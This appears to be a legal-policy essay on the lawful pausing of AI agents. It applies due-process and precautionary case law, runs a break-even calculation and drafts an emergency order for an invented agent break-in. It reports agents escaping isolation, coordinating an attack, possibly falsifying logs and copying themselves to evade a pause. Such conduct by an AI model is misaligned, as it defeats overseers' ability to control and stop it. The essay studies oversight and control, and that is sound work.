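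The safety side can also argue that harmful systems usually run for too long. Perez examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found that in roughly 80% of them nothing stopped the system. This figure calls for caution because two language models did the first round of coding. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60%. The database also covers only reported harms, so it can't be used to measure how often officials or companies stop harmless systems, which is the mistake that worries the other side.

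The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would put the safety approach into law. Developers of certain powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability in some circumstances, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026). Its measures range from suspending one pattern of use to shutting down a whole system, so the bill allows measures milder than a full pause.

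### Mathews: how much procedure, and when?

The US constitution forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which normally means some kind of hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) explains how to decide whether a hearing can wait. A state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that a worker named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his benefits stopped. He argued that he should have had a full hearing beforehand. The justices weighed three factors:

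1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of extra safeguards.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so a mistake would probably hurt him less than it would hurt someone on welfare, and he would receive the missing payments if he won later. The decision to stop his benefits rested on fairly routine medical reports, and full hearings on demand would have cost a great deal.

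The result is less clear for a pause of agents. The private interest may be as minor as a delayed holiday booking or as serious as a clinic's ability to schedule dialysis. The risk of a mistake is higher than in Eldridge's case because experts can disagree about whether a flaw is dangerous, as the government and Anthropic did in June. A shopkeeper who misses orders during the pause is also unlikely to be compensated later. Only the third factor clearly favours pausing agents before a hearing, and only when the danger is developing too quickly to hold one first.

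The case also does not support a stop without warning. Before his benefits ended, Eldridge received a summary of the evidence and the agency's reasons, and he could reply in writing. An official who can wait a day could give a model provider a similar chance to respond by sending it the test results and asking what narrower fix is available.

### Hodel: stopping a mine on the spot

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a better precedent for the safety approach, because the Supreme Court approved orders that took effect without a hearing. A federal law required the Interior Secretary to halt a surface coal mine immediately if an inspection found a violation that put the public in imminent danger. Congress had in mind the 1972 collapse of a mine-waste dam at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia. The flood killed 124 people and left 4,000 homeless, according to the judgment on FindLaw.

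A trial judge had blocked the immediate orders. Inspectors had issued three against one company that were later overturned on appeal, and the company had lost a lot of money. The Supreme Court disagreed with the judge, reasoning that the three reversals showed the review procedure was working. That does little to help a company that has already lost the money, but the justices were deciding whether the law could operate fairly, not whether every order had been right.

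The mining law had several limits that a power to stop agents would also need. It defined imminent danger, and an inspector had to find such a danger at a particular mine. For a less serious violation, the inspector first had to give the operator a reasonable time to fix it. The Secretary had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. An order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the site.

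The Commerce Department's open-ended letter to Anthropic had few of these features. An official who relied on Hodel to defend a similar letter would be claiming the power to act first without meeting the conditions that made it acceptable. The justices also warned that a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action might change the result, so officials who repeatedly ordered pauses on weak evidence could weaken the power for other officials too.

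### Pfizer: uncertain risks in European law

European judges have considered a harder case, in which the danger might not exist. In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. The Council, which is made up of national ministers, feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drug and pass that resistance to people. The science was unsettled, and the EU's own advisory committee saw no immediate risk.

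The ministers relied on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before science has confirmed it. The judges accepted that the ministers could act without conclusive evidence. But *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's case law, quotes them as ruling out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Officials must have experts assess how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. They may then decide how much risk is acceptable for the public, but they may not require zero risk. *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day, concerned the same regulation.

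In Pfizer, the court let the Council depart from the scientific committee's advice, but only with reasons of comparable scientific quality. That rule would have been useful in June 2026. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers thought highly of the company's safeguards. Under the rule, a minister could still have stopped the model, but would have had to explain in technical terms why those safeguards were not enough.

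Precautionary measures are also supposed to be provisional, and officials must review them as evidence arrives. The feed regulation told the European Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, but the ban was still in force when the judges ruled in September 2002. A duty to review does not end a measure unless there is a consequence when officials fail to justify keeping it.

The test in Pfizer is more lenient to governments than a strict necessity test. The judges looked for a manifest error, so they would uphold a reasonable choice between two uncertain options. That test suits a ban on a farm additive, since farmers could still raise and sell their animals without the additive. It suits a pause of all agents less well, because the pause would burden a far more varied group of people, most of whom have no part in the danger.

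### Whose rights does a pause affect?

The comparison with shutdowns works best for bystanders. Someone whose bookkeeping agent is paused because a stranger's agent attacked a bank is in much the same position as someone who loses mobile data because of a riot across town. Both are harmed by the response even though they are the least able to remove the danger.

The comparison with network shutdowns works less well in other respects. A shutdown can stop people from calling an ambulance or reading the news, whereas a pause of agents leaves telephones, email and websites running, and most people can still do the work by hand or with another model. This difference will shrink if hospitals and firms stop employing people who can work without agents. A judge should therefore ask what the affected customers can do during the pause in question, and not assume that the answer is the same every year.

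The answer also depends on the source of the danger. A mobile network shutdown disables a working service because some people misuse it. A faulty agent may itself be the hazard, which makes stopping it more like grounding an aircraft. But when criminals use a properly functioning agent to write fraudulent letters, a general pause resembles a network shutdown, because it penalizes all users for what a few do.

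Whether an AI system's output counts as protected speech is unsettled in the United States. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The UN covenant on civil rights expressly protects the same interest. A court can therefore protect users' right to receive a model's output without deciding whether that output is itself protected speech.

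Much of what agents do, such as transferring money or deleting a database, is conduct rather than speech in the ordinary sense, even though they do it by producing text. A free speech claim would be weak against an order that disabled payment tools and strong against one that stopped a model from answering questions. By that measure, the June order was closer to a limit on speech than an order stopping July's runaway agents would have been, because officials were reportedly worried about what the models might tell people.

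Some writers would also give rights to the agents themselves. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes procedures for AI systems that the law treats as persons, modelled on quarantine and on the confinement of people whose mental illness makes them dangerous. Each system could name a representative in advance, because it would be unconscious while a board reviewed its case. None of the laws or rulings on shutdowns and pauses described so far gives an AI agent rights, so the proposal would not affect a pause today. It does favour keeping a stopped system intact instead of deleting it, which would also help investigators. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the model and its operating records after a stop.

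The people whom agents might injure also have rights. A government that let agents keep disrupting an intensive care unit while it prepared for a hearing would fail the unit's patients. The rights approach therefore needs an emergency exception, like the one in California's law on cutting phone service.

### When a company pauses its own service

When OpenAI paused its own agents in July 2026, it did not have to show that the pause was necessary, because companies are not parties to the UN covenant. States that have joined the covenant owe duties to the people under their authority. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, states have a duty to protect human rights, while companies have a responsibility to respect them by avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with any harm they cause. The principles do not create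 new legal obligations.

The distinction between a provider's shutdown and a state's order makes practical sense, because a provider can switch off only what it runs and its customers can usually go to a competitor, while a state can stop every provider at once and punish those that refuse. It would also be strange to make a company keep a dangerous product running until it had proved that stopping was the mildest option. Customers who lose service still have their contracts, and consumer law may help them.

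Under the Guiding Principles, a company should nevertheless look for likely harm to people before it acts, and offer a way to complain. A cloud company that hosts hospital agents would therefore need to find out in advance which customers cannot safely lose service. A company with no real competitors has a stronger reason to do this, since its customers cannot leave.

When an official asks for a "voluntary" pause, it is harder to tell whether the company or the state decided on it. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, under protest. Such a request gives customers no order to challenge, even if the company privately fears what will happen if it refuses. If officials threatened a penalty, or had recently used one against a competitor, a court should treat the pause as the government's own act and ask for its legal basis.

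### A break-even sum

Officials who must decide quickly can start by comparing the loss a pause is expected to prevent with the cost of the pause (C). The expected loss prevented is the probability of the harm (p) times the size of the loss (L) times the share of that loss the pause would prevent (s). The pause is worth its cost if p × L × s > C, so the break-even probability is C ÷ (L × s).

In a hypothetical case, 400,000 small firms use the same agent to pay their bills. A researcher shows officials that a hidden instruction in an invoice can make the agent send money to a stranger. If criminals exploit the flaw widely before the developer fixes it, the firms will lose $6 billion. Pausing the agent for three days would cost each firm $150 a day, or $180 million in total. It would prevent only 60% of the loss, because some firms run copies that the developer cannot reach. Disabling just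 the agent's payment tools would cost $30 million and prevent 50% of the loss.

| Choice | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even probability, $6 billion loss | Break-even probability, $100 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable payment tools, compared with doing nothing | $30 million | 50% | 1% | 0.6 in a million |
| Pause the whole agent, compared with doing nothing | $180 million | 60% | 5% | 3 in a million |
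| Pause the whole agent, compared with disabling payment tools | $150 million more | 10 points more | 25% | 15 in a million |

Suppose officials put the probability of widespread theft at 10%. The full pause passes the test, since its expected benefit is $360 million and it costs $180 million, a net gain of $180 million. But disabling the payment tools is better, since its expected benefit is $300 million and it costs $30 million, a net gain of $270 million. An official who compares the full pause only with doing nothing will miss this. The third row compares the two measures with each other, as a necessity test requires, and on that comparison the full pause is justified only if the probability of theft is at least 25%.

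The last column shows how the calculation can go wrong. An official might argue that the flaw could be an early sign of agents escaping human control, and put the possible loss at $100 trillion. A three-day pause would then be justified if the probability were above three in a million, and a year-long pause at the same daily cost would be justified at about one in 2,700. The comparison with the milder measure would hardly matter, because a probability of 15 in a million would be enough to justify choosing the full pause instead.

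Nobody can measure a probability like that. An official may estimate it at one in a thousand and a critic at one in a billion from the same evidence, and the result of the calculation depends on whose estimate is used. Since almost any new technology has some imaginable path to catastrophe, the argument would justify almost any pause, for as long as the official wanted to renew it.

A total in dollars also doesn't show who bears the losses. A cost of $180 million may be $450 for each of 400,000 firms, or it may include harm to a few hundred patients who miss treatment. A court that takes rights seriously has to consider the harm to those patients separately.

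### Keeping the large number under control

Decisions about pausing agents should take very large losses into account. A 2% chance that an agent would shut down a country's electricity grid is a good reason to act, and waiting for certainty would be reckless. But the calculation of expected loss needs a rule about which probabilities may go into it.

Under the Pfizer ruling, officials need some tested or observed reason to think that a harm can happen before they calculate the expected harm. This evidence can concern the steps that would lead to the harm, which answers the usual objection that an unprecedented catastrophe leaves no earlier cases to study and that a demand for evidence would therefore make officials act too late. In July, for example, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Documented behaviour like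 that would justify a short pause of the agents involved, whereas speculation about what a future model might do would not.

Officials must also consider the dangers of stopping agents. At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013, firefighters fighting a fire on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed, which cut off the supply to the air brakes. The train later rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. A sudden pause of agents could similarly leave changes to a hospital's records half-finished, or take away tools that defenders are using to fight an attack. If officials count a remote chance of catastrophe as a reason for a pause, they must also take into account any remote chance that the pause will cause one.

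A short pause does less harm than a long one, and it gives investigators time to test what they had only guessed. In the invented case, they might find within three days that banks already block most of the fraudulent transfers, and lower their estimate of the probability from 10% to 1%. The full pause would then be worse than even doing nothing, and it should end.

For that to happen, the government has to prove its case again at each renewal, using what it has learned since the last one. A short time limit is not enough, because officials can issue one order after another, as they did with shutdowns in Jammu and Kashmir. A possible loss of $100 trillion would also outweigh the harm of a pause at every renewal, so an official who repeats only that figure on the fourth day should be denied an extension.

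Aviation law puts the burden of proving safety on the manufacturer. The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date, and the aircraft returned in November 2020, after 20 months, once Boeing and the airlines could meet the regulator's conditions for new software and training. That works for one product with an identified fault, because its maker can repair it and passengers can use other aircraft in the meantime. It would be a poor rule for pausing every agent in a country, because no company could prove that all the others' agents were safe, and the pause might never end.

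## What would a lawful order pausing AI agents have to say?

A lawful order would cite the law that allows it, describe what the agents have done, explain why milder measures would not be enough, and state when the pause ends. It would stop as few agents as the danger allows and lapse within days unless officials justified it again. Current American and European laws do not clearly provide for such an order. Most of these requirements come from the rules on network shutdowns, but the exact deadlines would be new.

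### An invented break-in

In an invented case, a provider runs 40,000 agents on its own servers for 3,000 customers. These include a hospital group, whose 900 agents book operating theatres and dialysis sessions, and a payments firm, whose agents pay wages. At 2:10 a.m. on a Tuesday, a software company warns the provider that agents are breaking into its systems with stolen passwords. Engineers trace the attack to 200 agents, all using the same version of the model. In total, 10,000 agents use that version, including all of the hospital group's.

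The provider cancels the 200 agents' credentials and ends their sessions. It refuses to go further because it believes it has caught them all, but it may be wrong. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* takes these figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Stopping after catching 200 of those attackers would have left about 500 running.

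Suppose a statute lets the head of a national AI safety agency order a pause, and she is considering four measures. The table assumes that every intruding agent does equal harm, that 80% of lawful work needs network access, and that 10% of the intruders would get around a network cut. None of the measures removes programs that the agents have already left on other companies' computers.

| Measure | Lawful work halted | Harm stopped if 200 agents are involved | Harm stopped if 1,000 are, all on the suspect version | Harm stopped if 2,000 are, half on the suspect version |
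|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the 200 | Under 1% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| Suspend the model version | 25% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Cut network access for all agents | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Stop everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If only 200 agents are involved, any order beyond revoking them fails the necessity test, even on the strict German reading. If 1,000 are involved and all use the suspect version, suspending that version is the mildest measure that works.

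With 2,000 intruders across several versions, a German court could accept a full stop because the network cut leaves 200 of them running. A Canadian court might reject a full stop because the network cut prevents 90% of the harm, which arguably achieves the aim in a real and substantial manner.

The agency head also has to consider combinations of measures. She could suspend the suspect version and let the other 30,000 agents reach only addresses that their customers have approved, such as a company's own payroll system. Assume this limit blocks four-fifths of the remaining intrusions and a fifth of the remaining lawful work. Together the two steps stop 90% of the harm and halt 40% of the lawful work. The network cut stops the same share of the harm but halts twice as much lawful work, so it is unnecessary on any reading of the necessity test.

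At 3 a.m. she doesn't know how many agents are involved. Suppose her engineers put the chances of 200, 1,000 and 2,000 intruders at 50%, 30% and 20%. Revoking the 200 would leave an average of 600 intruders running. Suspending the version would leave an average of 200, and the combination would leave 40. Moving from revocation to suspension therefore stops 400 more intruders on average and halts about a quarter of the lawful work. The combination stops another 160 and halts 15 percentage points more. A full stop would stop the last 40 but halt the remaining 60% of the work. The combination is the best choice for the first night, unless she has evidence that even a few intruders could do something catastrophic.

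Those percentages are guesses, and using them in the break-even sum described earlier would not make it more reliable. But the pause itself produces evidence. If she suspends the version and the break-ins stop at every company under attack, the wider spread becomes less likely and she can start lifting the address limit. She should rely on the attacked companies' records to judge whether the break-ins have stopped, because intruders might falsify the provider's logs.

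The order should protect the hospital group's work by moving it to an older version of the model that can reach only the group's own systems. This is safer than exempting the group's 900 agents outright. If 1,000 of the 10,000 agents on the suspect version are intruders, about 90 of the hospital group's agents could be among them, so an exemption would leave possible attackers inside a hospital. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the proposed act could similarly require developers to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version.

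### Cutting off the internet or the power

If agents seemed to be copying themselves elsewhere, an official might want to disconnect much more than one provider. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, assesses a global internet shutdown. It covers only an extreme case, in which an AI outside human control has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer also assumes that the United States would have to act alone and quickly.

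Vermeer doubts that the shutdown would work. The internet has few central points of failure, and many of the organisations whose cooperation the United States would need are in other countries. Some traffic would still get through by other routes, and a capable AI might use them too. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from each machine, without the internet to coordinate the work. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems.

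His assessment is preliminary and rests on reasoning about how the internet is built, without any test or simulation. It still puts a heavy burden on anyone proposing such a shutdown. An official might pass the lenient suitability test by showing that the shutdown would slow the AI's spread. The necessity and balancing tests would be far harder to pass, because the shutdown would certainly cause harm for a doubtful benefit.

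Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his doubts do not apply to a pause at one provider. He favours having governments and companies agree on plans before a crisis so that they can respond quickly, both locally and nationally.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that American officials could not cut the power to a data centre both quickly and lawfully. Even if they cut it, backup generators and batteries might keep the agents running. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper places disconnection from the grid last of six escalating responses, after monitoring, cancelling credentials, shutting down the model, closing the data centre and forcing network companies to disconnect it.

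Colgan and his co-authors also show why an order has to go to a company that can stop the agent. In their example, a firm licenses a model from its developer, adapts it for hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The developer has no control over the resulting agent, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. The official would have to order the firm to stop it, or the data centre's operator if the firm could not or would not act. In the invented break-in, the provider runs the servers, so one order to the provider is enough.

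### The order in plain words

The agency head's order could read roughly as follows.

1. Legal power: I am the head of the agency, and I make this order under the section of the statute that lets me pause agents that are seriously damaging other people's computer systems.
2. Facts: Since 2:10 a.m. we have confirmed that 200 agents broke into 14 companies' systems. All 200 use the same model version. My engineers estimate that between 200 and 2,000 agents are involved, and their reasons are attached.
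3. Alternatives rejected: Revoking the 200 agents could leave 1,800 intruders running. Suspending the version without any other measure could leave 1,000. Cutting off every agent's network access would halt twice as much lawful work as this order and probably stop no more intruders. A full stop would halt all lawful work to catch a small number of additional intruders.
4. Scope: The provider must suspend the named version. Its other agents may reach only addresses that their customers have approved. Customers keep access to their own data.
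5. Exemptions: The provider must move the hospital group's work to the previous version, limited to the group's own systems. The payments firm's agents may finish or reverse any transfer they have started.
6. Duration: The order starts at 3:10 a.m. on Tuesday and ends no later than 2:10 a.m. the following Tuesday. I must lift any part of it as soon as a narrower measure would be enough.
7. Automatic lapse: If no judge has confirmed the order by 2:10 a.m. on Wednesday, it ends and the provider may restore service without asking me.
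8. Reviewer: The judge on call will review the order with the help of an independent engineer whom the court appoints and pays.
9. Publication: I will publish this order by 8:10 a.m. today. I may black out the method of attack and the names of the attacked companies for up to seven days.
10. Challenge: The provider, its customers and anyone who depends on a paused service may apply to the judge by email, without a fee. I have to prove that the order is necessary.

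The third paragraph matters most, because it lets a judge check whether the official considered the available measures. If the provider shows that the official's engineers missed a simple way to limit agents to approved addresses on the suspect version too, the case for suspending that version becomes much weaker.

The sixth paragraph combines a fixed end date with the French rule that a complete block ends once a narrower measure is available.

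### From the first minutes to the first week

The deadlines run from the first warning at 2:10 a.m.

| Deadline | What happens | Reason for the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The provider stops the 200 agents and preserves their records | It controls the servers and needs no order, and the agents can steal more passwords every minute |
| 30 minutes | The provider alerts the agency | Other companies may be under attack without knowing it |
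| 1 hour | The agency head orders any wider pause, by telephone if necessary | She needs time to hear the provider's count and ask about narrower measures |
| 6 hours | She sends the written order to the judge and publishes it | The basic facts are available, and customers arriving at work need to know why their agents have stopped |
| 24 hours | The judge confirms, narrows or ends the order | Many customers can work by hand for a day, but the harm grows after that |
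| 72 hours | The provider and customers have a full hearing, and the engineer reports | The engineer has had time to search the records and compare them with the attacked companies' logs |
| 7 days | The order lapses, and any further pause needs a new order based on new evidence | Companies have had time to change stolen passwords, so the original reasons are out of date |

The six-hour deadline follows California's rule for cutting phone service in an emergency. India's time limits would be too long here, because a committee of officials can take five days to review an order that may last 15 days.

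Recent American experience supports the automatic lapse. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, recounts how states reacted to governors' use of emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both limits came only after governors had used the powers, and Cato wants states to set limits for AI emergencies beforehand.

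A week is a reasonable limit for one provider, because most of the evidence is in computer records that engineers can search within days. It might be too short if the agents had entered the systems of hundreds of companies that kept poor records. The agency could then apply for another week, but it would have to explain what it learned in the first.

### Existing duties and proposed ones

Much of the draft order goes beyond current law. The table separates existing duties from the additions.

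| Part of the order | Existing law | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A limit on rights needs a clear legal basis, but no American federal statute clearly supplies one for pausing domestic customers' agents | A statute that names the official and the trigger |
| Alternatives | Under the UN covenant on civil rights, a state must show that a limit on expression is necessary | A list of rejected measures in the order itself |
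| Essential services | India's Supreme Court requires officials to consider exempting them from internet shutdowns | A duty to keep hospital work going where that is safe |
| Duration | India caps each telecom suspension at 15 days | Lapse after a day without a judge's approval, and after a week in any case |
| Review | The US constitution can allow a prompt hearing after an emergency order | A judge on call and a court-appointed engineer |
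| Publication | India requires it for telecom suspensions | Publication within six hours, with redactions that expire |

Two American proposals would supply some of these additions. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Triggers for an order include unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and an AI system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

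The invented break-in probably meets only the second of these triggers, which is broad enough that it could also cover an agent that spends a night working on the wrong spreadsheet. But the bill applies only to companies that, among other conditions, earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. To reach that figure, the invented provider's 3,000 customers would have to pay an average of about $167,000 each a year.

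California's proposal followed an executive order in which Governor Gavin Newsom described agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security controls (State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026)). In November 2026 his administration recommended mandatory safety standards and a state power to shut down dangerous models (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature enacts them.

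According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control before ordering a shutdown. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. An investigation would follow every shutdown.

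These conditions are close to the necessity test that courts apply to network shutdowns. Neither the governor's announcement nor UA.News' report mentions a maximum length or a duty to publish the order. Without a fixed end date, the developer has to go to court to end a pause that has lasted too long. The high threshold might also exclude the hypothetical break-in, which is serious but not obviously catastrophic. A legislature could set a lower threshold for brief, narrow pauses and reserve the higher one for stopping a whole provider.

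### Agents are faster than reviewers

An agent can copy a password file in seconds, before a judge could act. Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act doubt that even the official issuing the order would be in time. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, as saying that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He thinks officials are more likely to misuse it.

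He is probably right about the first minutes, so the timetable leaves them to the provider. A government order is useful later, when a provider refuses to act or has underestimated the problem. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* similarly describes California's proposed power as one for cases where companies refuse to contain their systems. The judge's task is to stop a pause from lasting too long, and acting within a day is fast enough to do so.

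Speed also depends on practice. Homeland Security News Wire recommends "stand-down drills", including drills for agents working together, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and checks that they are inactive and have lost access. A provider that had run one would know whether it could suspend a version in five minutes and what would stop working in a hospital if it did.

Thierer's concern about misuse is a reason to define the order's scope precisely. The bill sets fines of up to $20 million a day for breaching an emergency order, so a provider unsure which agents a vague order covered would have a strong reason to switch them all off.

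### The provider holds the evidence

The provider knows which agents ran and what they did, but it loses money when they stop. It may underestimate how many agents were involved or, if it wants customers to blame the government, claim that no narrower measure is possible. Outside auditors can also depend on the company. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The Californian recommendations suggest that state officials could assign auditors so that companies no longer choose their own.

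A court-appointed engineer avoids the same problem if she can read the original records and compare them with those of the attacked companies. The provider should have to preserve its records from the first warning onward. If it withholds them without a good reason, the judge could assume for a day that the higher estimate of 2,000 intruders is correct. Likewise, if the agency withholds its own analysis, the judge should assume that a narrower measure would have worked.

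### Publication could help attackers

An order that described the method of attack would let others learn it before companies had fixed the weakness. The agents might read the order too. If the agency announced at 2:30 a.m. that it would suspend a version at 3:10, agents with internet access would have 40 minutes to copy themselves elsewhere.

The agency can avoid both problems by publishing only after the pause has started and by redacting the technical method. As with a network shutdown, it has no similar reason to hide the order's legal terms. The judge should see the full text, and the redactions should expire after seven days unless the agency shows that the weakness has not been fixed.

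### Agents in several countries

The provider in the invented case can stop every agent on its own servers, wherever its customers live. That helps contain the attack, but it also lets one government cut off people in other countries. A foreign hospital should therefore have the same right to challenge the order as a domestic one, and the same protection for its patients. The agency should warn the authorities in affected countries at the one-hour mark and share with them technical details blacked out of the public version.

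California's report acknowledges that models already on independent outside servers are difficult to disable, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper. Colgan and his co-authors note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it could run in many more places. If half of the intruders had moved abroad, the pause would prevent only about half as much harm, while customers would lose just as much. The agency head would have to revise her estimates and might find that she could justify only a narrower pause.

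She would also need help from foreign governments, which may first want proof of who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It reports that attributing the attack correctly was a key need in shaping the international response. A written order with dated facts and preserved records would give other governments evidence to check before they paused their own agents.
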